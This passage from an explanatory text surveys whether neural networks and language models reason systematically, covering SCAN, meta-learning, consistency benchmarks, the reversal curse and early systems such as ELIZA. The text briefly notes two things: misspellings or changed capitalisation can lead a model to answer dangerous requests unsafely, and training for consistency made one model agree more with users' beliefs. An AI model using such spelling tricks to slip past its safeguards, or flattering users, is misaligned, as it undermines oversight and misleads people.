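                      0.8   −0.6

sum                   3.0   −1.0
                      2.0    1.0
```

Four units can hold the sum. To recover the lover, the network multiplies each row of the grid by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adds the products. The top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is John. The same calculation with the loved vector gives (3, 1), the girl. For "the girl loves John", the grid would have 2.6 and 1.8 in the top row and 2.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row, and the same two calculations would give the girl as the lover and John as the loved. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A fuller version would also have a role for the verb.

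Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters could answer with a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes and disputes. If a network's representations have no structure, the network can only associate one thing with another, which is not enough to explain thought. If they do have structure, the network merely implements a symbolic system and adds nothing to the theory of thought. Smolensky's side can reply that none of the four units stands for John and that the network processes all four numbers together, so the symbols are only our description of what it does.

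Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, set the stricter condition that binding must leave the representations of the role and the filler unchanged. In the example above, John contributes 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 to the grid as lover but 0.8, −0.6, 1.6 and −1.2 as loved, so he is recognisable as the same man only after unbinding. One alternative they discuss binds by timing. The neurons for "lion" fire in step with those for "larger", and then the neurons for "monkey" fire in step with those for "smaller", so the same neurons can represent the lion in any role.

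Whether a network merely implements symbols matters a great deal for a theory of the mind, but much less for building a machine that follows a rule. For that purpose, the tensor product is only a partial answer to premise 4. It shows that a network can be systematic if a designer chooses suitable role vectors and a binding operation, but not that a network will learn anything similar from examples.

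### The past-tense network

By 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained a network on the regular past tense, a rule that every English-speaking child learns. Linguists usually assumed that speakers add "-ed" by rule and memorise exceptions such as "came". In a remark that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, Rumelhart proposed instead that a single process produces both.

The network had 460 input units for features of a verb's sound and 460 output units for features of its past tense, with one layer of learned weights between them. Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds. For example, "jump" would be #ju, jum, ump and mp#, with letters in place of sounds and # for a word boundary. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, mostly regular. Like many children, the network got irregular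 verbs right at first, then for a time produced forms like "comed", and later returned to the correct forms.

In a 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the training schedule had produced this resemblance to children. The errors began when the experimenters added many regular verbs to the training at once, and children experience no such sudden change. The coding also lost information. "Algal" and "algalgal", two words in an Australian language, contain the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. It also couldn't distinguish "ring" from "wring", whose past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", because its input represented only sound.

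New verbs were the most direct test of whether the network could follow a rule. It got about 90 per cent of the output features right but often failed to produce the right word. For "mail" it gave "membled", for "squat" it gave "squakt", and for "jump" and "pump" it gave no past tense strongly enough to count. The rule "take the stem and add -ed" copies the stem, whatever it is. The network had no copying operation, so it had to learn separately how each sound feature in the input affected each feature in the output. Pinker and Prince concluded that regular verbs need a rule and that associative memory is better suited to irregular ones.

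Later networks did much better. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a recurrent network that read and wrote words one sound at a time. It correctly formed the past tense of nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen in training. But in 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks did not consistently match people's preferences for the past tense of invented verbs, and that the match varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

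### SCAN

English verbs are a messy test, because a new verb usually sounds like some familiar one. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, therefore invented a small language, SCAN, in which they could control exactly what was new. The network reads a command and has to produce a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
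| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands, and a short list of rules settles what each command means. For example, the actions for "x twice" are the actions for x, done two times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, some with attention, five times each in every experiment. The best version in each test scored as follows:

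| What was new in the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it only alone | 1.2% |

The network could not have achieved the first result just by memorising whole commands, because none of the test commands had occurred in training. A network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent of the rest right. But the parts of the test commands had nearly always occurred in training, in similar contexts.

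In the length test, the networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. Only some of their errors came from stopping too early. When the experimenters forced the best network to continue to the right length, its score rose to 60.2 per cent, but it still got most of the 48-action commands wrong.

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" comes from how often the action occurred in training. Commands like "walk left" also require LTURN, so that action appeared in many combinations. JUMP occurred only as the answer to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that one of their networks had learned for different commands, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", while "jump" scored at most 0.15 with any other command. The network had therefore not learned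 to represent "jump" as a verb like "run". When its training also included 8 combined commands with "jump", it got 38.3 per cent of the others right. With 32 it got 88.4 per cent, but someone who had understood the rule would not have needed so many examples.

Even the successful networks made strange errors. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

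*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. That would make the high scores less impressive, but it does not explain the low ones. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and a colleague tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", instead of a new verb learned in isolation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks, which have a different design, did better on SCAN, but their errors followed no systematic pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

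### Practice at generalising

For their next attempt, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a small standard transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, and changed the way it was learning. Ordinary training gives a network many examples of a single task whose rules never change. Lake and Baroni instead gave theirs 100,000 small tasks, called episodes, each with its own rules:

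1. A program invents rules that give meanings to nonsense words. Some words stand for a coloured circle, and others for an operation on circles.
2. The network receives up to 14 worked examples as part of its input, together with a new instruction. It never sees the rules.
3. The network answers, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to bring the answer closer to the target.
4. The next episode has different rules, so remembering what "dax" meant is of no use. It pays to get better at working out meanings from the examples and combining them.

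This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. For the test, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights and gave it rules it had not been trained on. In one version, "dax" meant red, "wif" meant green and "lug" meant blue. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped the order of the phrases on either side of it. So "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green.

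Twenty-five people learned the same language from the same 14 examples, which stayed on the screen while they answered. They gave the right sequence in 80.7 per cent of cases, compared with 82.4 per cent for the network. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right in 72.5 per cent of cases and the network in 77.8 per cent. Both sometimes treated an operation word as if it stood for a single circle.

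But the first two scores were close partly because Lake and Baroni had replaced some of the correct training targets with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people make them. Their best trained network got everything right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a sampled one. The more informative result is therefore that a network with no symbolic component could become so systematic.

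They also tested this kind of training on SCAN, changing the meanings of words from one episode to the next. Their transformer got 99.27 per cent of the new "jump" commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22 per cent wrong with meta-learning. On COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical notation, the error rate for new words and word combinations fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent.

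Even with meta-learning, the network had a 100 per cent error rate on SCAN's longer sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the words and combinations are new. The network also could not produce an output symbol that it had never been trained to produce. Lake and Baroni did not test it on the full complexity of natural language.

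### Have networks caught up with people?

Griffiths, Lake and three other researchers have since made the much broader claim that neural networks show compositionality, productivity and inductive biases comparable to people's "when evaluated against the same empirical standards". Productivity is the ability to handle structures not encountered before, and inductive biases are the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over another.

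The standard matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly relied on thought experiments about what people can do, and actual people make mistakes. Many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Language models make the same kind of mistake, and Griffiths and colleagues reasonably point out that it can't count against the models alone.

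The strongest evidence comes from the 2023 experiment, which compared people and a network on identical questions, but it used only one artificial language, and the network had practised on thousands of similar ones. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-trained network, like people, learned a rule-like task better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. For large language models, the evidence covers many more kinds of task, but the comparison with people is looser. Griffiths and colleagues cite a model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and they describe some of their evidence as anecdotal. They also acknowledge that a change of capitalisation or a misspelling can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and that a gap in compositionality remains, though it is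 "smaller than ever before".

The paper qualifies its main claim in its conclusion, which says it is not claiming that AI systems match people's inductive biases. Large language models train on trillions of words, while a human learner needs an estimated 10 to 100 million, and models trained on only that much text have much weaker language abilities. The main claim therefore holds up reasonably well for how networks perform after training, but not for how they learn.

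Griffiths and colleagues concede that new architectures did not bring systematicity by themselves, even when the training data were perfectly systematic. One example is the transformer that failed on "jump" after ordinary training. This partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that nothing in a network's architecture ensures systematicity. But they also thought a symbolic architecture was the only known mechanism for producing it, and meta-learning is now another, at least within the range of what a network has practised.

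These networks also learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, including human language, mathematics and program code. Some reasoning models also had symbolic programs checking their answers during training. The success of language models therefore can't show that networks would develop such abilities without symbolic material to learn from. According to Griffiths and colleagues, networks trained on the kind of input a child receives do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Learning from symbolic material doesn't make the resulting ability fake, since people also learn words and arithmetic from other people. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) recommended training machines among symbol users for this reason.

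There is also some evidence from inside transformers, where researchers have found attention heads that copy an earlier token largely regardless of what it is. This copying is close to what a variable does in a rule, and the past-tense network lacked it. In one case, several heads work together to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". However, Griffiths and colleagues note that small changes in sentence structure break this mechanism.

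### Is human performance the right standard?

A network that shares people's errors is a better model of human thought than one that makes none, but matching human performance is a poor standard for a machine that has to apply a tax rule or carry out a long calculation. If each step had the 80.7 per cent success rate of the people in the 2023 experiment, and errors were independent, ten steps in a row would all succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. Even at an error rate of 0.22 per cent per step, a hundred-step calculation would contain an error about one time in five.

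Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people often perform better with more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper. They took this as evidence that people know the rule and make mistakes because memory and attention are limited. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, suggest making the same allowance for language models, which may fail at a task even when they have the ability it tests. They add that a model may also score well without that ability, because it saw the test questions in training or found another way to get the answers.

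A language model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a large language model to break each SCAN command into shorter commands, translate those in order and reuse the earlier translations. With 14 worked examples and no further training, it got at least 99 per cent of the commands right, including the long ones. When they only asked it to reason step by step, it got 16 per cent right. The model could apply the rules to long commands, but people had to show it how to divide up the problem. SCAN had also been public for years by then, so the model may have seen parts of it in training.

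Even a score of 99 per cent is an average over the commands in a test, and a poor guide to how a network will do on other kinds of command, such as the longer sequences that Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network got wrong. The small symbolic program that generated SCAN's answers gets all 20,910 commands right by definition, and adding "hop" would take only one extra line. But it cannot interpret "jump two times", because nobody wrote a rule for "times".

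## Do language models contradict themselves?

Language models do contradict themselves, but a high test score can hide it because most tests ask each question only once. To find a contradiction, somebody has to ask the same question in different words and compare the answers.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CRTBench for this purpose. It has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. In one family, the model reads that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining:

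| Version | What the model is asked | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whether the ground is wet | Yes |
| Contrapositive | The same question, but the rule now reads "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | Yes |
| Double negation | Whether it is NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet | Yes |
| Negation flip | Whether the ground is not wet | No |
| Passive | Whether the ground is made wet | Yes |

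A rule and its contrapositive are true in exactly the same cases, so the change should make no difference. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if the model gets all five versions right. They ran the test in April 2026, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Base question right | Whole family right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
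| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Little of the gap arises because five questions give a model more chances to make a mistake than one. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered every version correctly 98.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95 per cent of the families. It passed 60.3 per cent. Most of its errors were on contrapositives and double negations, and almost none were on the passive versions, which change the grammar but not the logic.

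### When more reasoning hurts

With the reasoning setting on high, GPT-5.4-mini improved a great deal, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 per cent because two large changes cancelled out. GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50 to 94 per cent on nested negation, with questions like "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", plausibly because a model that writes out its steps can deal with one negation at a time. But it fell from 92 to 20 per cent on questions about "all" and "some".

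Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4's answers became too cautious with reasoning. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", up from 5 without reasoning, and the benchmark counts all of these answers as wrong. They don't know what caused the change. GPT-5.4 may have been allowing for categories with no members. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorn is white. If reasons like this explain some of the mistakes, those mistakes were pedantic rather than illogical.

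The episode also shows a weakness in the family consistency measure, which partly measures accuracy. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions would fail the family, even though its answers agree with one another. Gu and Chen also wrote the questions from templates and checked them themselves, and some of their labels are imprecise. For example, the "contrapositive" of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" asks whether someone who denied that cats are mammals would be incorrect. They tested only five models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

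### Other rewordings and newer models

Harder problems produce more contradictions. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) took puzzles that require several steps of deduction and replaced the rules with logically equivalent ones, such as "not P, or Q" for "if P then Q". OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and two other models changed their answers on 21.1 to 37.5 per cent of the puzzles, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the original puzzles a second time. Listing the equivalence rules in the prompt raised one model's accuracy on the rewritten puzzles from 67.7 to 70.4 per cent and lowered another's from 66.9 to 66.1.

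The rewritten puzzles may be harder to read than the originals, so Liu and colleagues compared two rewritten versions with each other. When they switched from one to the other, 12.5 per cent of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8 per cent from wrong to right, so neither version was much harder than the other. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a model that finds both versions hard would also make different mistakes on each. But another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, changed only 2.6 per cent of its answers when it saw the same wording again, compared with 18 to 19 per cent when it saw a different rewriting, so those changes came mostly from the wording rather than from random guessing.

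*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) covers 29 models, including newer Anthropic ones, and words like "probably" and "might". Claude Opus 4.7 got 78.1 per cent right when questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 20.8 per cent when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" is ambiguous in English, because people often say it to invite agreement, and "yes" then means that he will be there. A score so far below 50 per cent suggests that Opus usually took the question that way, rather than contradicting itself.

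Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are also doubtful. If Savir might be at a party, we can't conclude either that he probably will be there or that he probably won't. Yet the benchmark counts "yes" as the correct answer to whether it is false that he probably will be there. Hasan and colleagues had the models answer without written steps wherever possible, so their results are weak evidence of how well Opus does when it reasons first.

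### Believable conclusions

The argument that roses are flowers because both need water was an example of what psychologists call a content effect, in which the subject of an argument affects how people and language models judge its logic. Many people accept the invalid argument that all students read, some people who read write essays, and so some students write essays. Far fewer accept an equally invalid argument of the same form, that all students read, some people who read are professors, and so some students are professors.

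In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and several language models, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one, and their most common mistake was to call an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable. On easier problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content made little difference for either group.

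They also used a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. When the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, far more people correctly choose beer and 16. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules. On this task, the models were generally more accurate than the people and more affected by content.

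Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside the models. They first measured the effect on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it got these percentages right:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0 | 60.9 |
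| Invalid argument | 67.5 | 98.0 |

The size of the content effect is the model's average advantage when belief agrees with logic. Here it is the average of 100.0 − 60.9 and 98.0 − 67.5, or about 35 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the effect fell to about 10 points, and for the newer Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 points to about 1.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then took the difference between the model's average internal vector for arguments it called valid and its average for arguments it called invalid. This gave them a direction that separates "valid" from "invalid", and they found one for true and false statements in the same way. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the two directions scored between 0.48 and 0.64, while directions for unrelated distinctions stayed close to 0. Adding the "true" direction to the model's vectors could make it call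 an invalid argument valid, so the overlap is more than a coincidence of measurement.

The overlap can't fully explain the content effect, though, because the two directions overlapped just as much when the model wrote out its steps and the effect nearly disappeared. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which valid arguments mostly have true premises, but have not tested this. SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 to the problem in 2026.

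### Reasoning on from a contradiction

A contradiction can also be in the question. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, gave GPT-4o contradictory sets of premises, such as "A implies B", "A" and "not B". In 44 per cent of 800 questions, it reasoned as if the premises were consistent. Often it noted the conflict while checking the premises but still concluded B, because A is true and A implies B.

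Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 smaller models that anyone can download. They gave each model a chain of five rules leading from a fact to a conclusion, and a statement that contradicted a middle step, then asked whether the conclusion was true, false or indeterminate. They counted only "Indeterminate" as right. The seven models tuned to follow instructions scored between 0 and 0.3 per cent, and the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 per cent. The same models had mostly scored close to 100 per cent on chains of up to 128 rules with no contradiction.

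That contrast is less striking than it looks. In every chain without a contradiction, the correct answer was "True". A model that always answered "True" would have got a perfect score on those chains and zero on the contradictory ones, almost exactly what the instruction-tuned models scored. The prompt also had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, "True" isn't a mistake, since contradictory premises entail everything. GPT-4o's failure is more serious, because it ignored a conflict it had already written down. Cyc's truth maintenance system would at least have looked for a premise to reject.

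### The reversal curse

A model may also fail to answer a question even when the answer follows directly from something it can already state. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when asked who he was. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. Across many celebrities, GPT-4 named the parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

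Famous people's names occur much more often than their parents' names, so Berglund and colleagues also trained models on controlled text about invented people. After training on sentences that put a description before a name, a version of GPT-3 could supply the name for about 97 per cent of the descriptions, but it almost never supplied the description when given the name.

This happens because of how the models are trained. When a model trains on "Ben's mother is Anna", backpropagation raises the probability of "Anna" after "Ben's mother is". Nothing in that step raises the probability of "Ben" after "Anna's son is", because that is a different context with a different next word. A logic program stores one fact, mother(anna, ben), and can query it for either the mother or the child.

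The curse affects only what a model has learned in training. If "Ben's mother is Anna" is in the prompt, models can usually say who Anna's son is, because attention can pick out both names. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models then did much better on reversed questions. In 2025 a team that again included Andrew Lampinen had a model write out what followed from its training texts, including reversals, and added the results to the training data, which also helped. Both methods put the reversed fact into the training text, so they reduce the problem without giving the model a general rule that facts can be read both ways.

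A model that cannot identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is incomplete, like the lookup program that stored "q or p" and failed on "p or q", but it has not contradicted itself. It would contradict itself if it named someone else as her son.

### Why the answers can come apart

The family program answers every question about Anna from the same stored facts. If someone corrects a fact, every answer that depends on it changes. A language model has no central list of facts. It uses its weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, so two wordings of one question lead to two different calculations. The answers agree if training has made those calculations give matching results, but nothing else ensures that they do.

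Random sampling can add contradictions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both for "Is Anna Ben's mother?" and for "Is Ben Anna's son?". If a program picks each answer at random with those probabilities, the two will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time, even though the model gives both wordings the same probabilities. Always taking the most probable answer would prevent this, but not most of the contradictions in CRTBench, because Gu and Chen had already set the randomness to zero for every model that allowed it.

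Training does little to connect the answers directly. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that says it is not safe to drink alcohol when driving. Training on it makes "alcohol" more likely after "it is not safe to drink". It doesn't directly make "alcohol" less likely after "it is safe to drink", although a reader would infer that at once. A model can still learn the difference from other text. One very small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and only 0.00003 after "A computer is an". But Richardson and colleagues found that current models, before any further training, did poorly on a range of such tests, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some of them.

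Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the later stages of training have the same gap. Whether the target is an example answer, a human preference or a checkable solution, the procedure scores one answer at a time and adds up the scores, so a model can get a good total while its answers conflict. They propose adding a score for groups of answers, for example 0 if the answers to two paraphrases agree and −1 if they don't. The group score can't replace the ordinary one, because a model that says "yes" to every paraphrase agrees with itself perfectly even when "yes" is wrong.

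Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could also emerge from ordinary training, given enough varied examples. o4-mini's 96.9 per cent shows that ordinary training can produce high consistency, at least on short questions. But they doubt that it will be enough, because developers have already used most of the easily available text and the inconsistencies remain. Training for consistency has risks too. In one experiment they cite, it made a model more inclined to agree with the user's beliefs.

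### What written steps add

A transformer also does only a limited amount of computation for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Suppose somebody shuffles five cups a hundred times and asks where the first cup ended up. The natural method is to follow the shuffles one after another, but a model with 60 layers that answers immediately has only 60 rounds of processing to do this.

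In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps, with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on the precision of its numbers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, if each stage can do many simple counts in parallel. Most computer scientists believe that tracking five shuffled cups is outside this class. If they are right, any such transformer will fail once the list of shuffles is long enough.

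Written steps remove this limit. If the model writes down the position of the cups after each shuffle, it makes a new pass through all its layers for every step and can read the last position from the text. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that if the number of written steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Those problems include most of what people regard as practical computation.

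These results are about what some setting of the weights could do, and training may never find that setting. They don't explain why models fail on two or three negations. Resolving nested negations only requires determining whether their number is odd or even, and this problem is in TC⁰. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the problem perfectly in one pass. When GPT-5.4 fails on nested negation without written steps, the cause is more likely what it learned than a limit of its architecture.

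### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that written steps stop helping when problems become complex enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

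Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost perfectly with five disks and failed completely at around ten. Near the point of failure they began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude also failed a version of a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11 moves.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He argued that the largest towers needed more text than the models were allowed to write, and that some of the river puzzles had no solution, so models were marked wrong for not solving them. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write it even for 15 disks. Lawsen later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. He was right about the river puzzles, but the length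 limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, because 255 moves fit easily within it. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025 and found that models could solve very large river puzzles when a solution existed, but still had trouble with towers of about eight disks.

A sudden collapse could come from small errors adding up, even if the models were still reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish five disks without an error about 73 per cent of the time, eight disks about 8 per cent and ten disks almost never. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave the models the strategy and asked for only one move at a time, along with the resulting position of the disks. An ordinary program took a vote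 among several answers to each request and included the winning position in the next request. This suggests that the models could make individual moves well enough but lacked a way to stop small errors from adding up. A symbolic program can solve the puzzle in a few lines of code and doesn't make such errors.

### Hard answers and easy contradictions

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tier 4, its hardest part, contains research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

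Part of the reason language models can do this and still get double negation wrong is that the results come from different models tested under different conditions. GPT-5.4-mini scored its 60.3 per cent without extended reasoning, whereas a model working on a research problem can write at length, try several approaches and abandon those that fail. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a contradiction along the way doesn't lower the score if the model corrects it before answering.

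Training also favours this kind of success, because a model can practise on enormous numbers of mathematics problems with checkable answers. Developers much less often reward a model for giving the same answer when a question is reworded. When a whole proof matters, a proof checker can check every line of it, but not the model's other statements.

High accuracy limits how often a model can contradict itself. If a model answered 97.6 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly in each wording, with independent errors, two wordings of the same question would get conflicting answers about 5 per cent of the time. But GPT-5.4-mini's 98.9 per cent on the base questions did not predict its accuracy on the contrapositives, and FrontierMath has only one wording of each problem. None of the consistency tests described above included Astra, and its mathematics score does not show how often it contradicts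 itself.

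## Why are transformers fluent when earlier systems were not?

When a language model gets a contrapositive wrong, its English is usually still faultless. For decades, earlier programs could either respond to any sentence without understanding it or follow a conversation about one very small subject.

### ELIZA and SHRDLU

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first program designed explicitly for interaction with people. As Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains, keywords in the user's sentence trigger rules for taking it apart. Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me":

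1. The program finds the keyword "you".
2. A decomposition rule fits any sentence of the form "... you ... me". It cuts this one into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. A reassembly rule inserts the third piece into a ready-made frame, and the program prints "What makes you think I hate you?"

If the user had typed the made-up verb "flumph" instead of "hate", ELIZA would have printed "What makes you think I flumph you?" When no keyword matched, it printed something like "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can respond to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant.

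SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT a few years later, could answer the question "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" It controlled a robot arm above a table of toy blocks in a simulation and, according to *SHRDLU the Robot*, could also discuss the reasons for its actions. Winograd (1971) writes in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that the program combined a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the rest of the conversation and about the world.

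SHRDLU's small world made this possible. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can refer to a pyramid already on the block or to a block already in the box, and SHRDLU could check which description matched its table. For any other subject, somebody would have had to supply the words, facts and procedures by hand, and few subjects can be described as completely as a table of blocks.

### Too many parses

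Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, counted how quickly such readings multiply. "Put the block in the box on the table" has two. With "in the kitchen" added, there are five, and their parser found exactly as many readings as the formula below predicts:

| Prepositional phrases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 132 | 429 | 1,430 | 4,862 |

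These are the Catalan numbers. For n phrases, the count is C(2n, n) − C(2n, n−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For three phrases this gives 20 − 15 = 5. Words with two grammatical roles add more parses. Church and Patil discuss a sentence containing "to total with products near profits". It has five parses if "total" is a noun and two if it is a verb, so the parser has seven to consider.

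People seldom notice any of this because they know what usually goes in kitchens, but a grammar doesn't contain that knowledge. Improving a grammar's coverage tends to make the problem worse, since a rule added for one unusual sentence also creates new parses for ordinary ones. Coverage was also poor. In 2004 Timothy Baldwin and colleagues ran the English Resource Grammar, which experts had spent many years building, on general written English. Its lexicon contained all the words in about a third of the sentences, and it found at least one parse for 57 per cent of those.

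Ambiguity had already damaged machine translation. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program of the time could translate "The box was in the pen", because choosing between a writing pen and a child's playpen takes knowledge of their sizes. In 1966 the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and had no immediate prospect of becoming useful. Most American funding then stopped for over a decade.

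### Counting word sequences

From the late 1980s, many researchers gave up on complete grammars and instead estimated which word was likely to come next. The simplest way is to count how often one word follows another. If "I" occurs three times in a collection of text and "I am" occurs twice, the estimated probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. A bigram model bases its estimate on one previous word, and a trigram model uses two.

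The standard measure of such predictions is perplexity. For a text of N words, it is

```
perplexity = (1 / P(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)) ^ (1/N)
```

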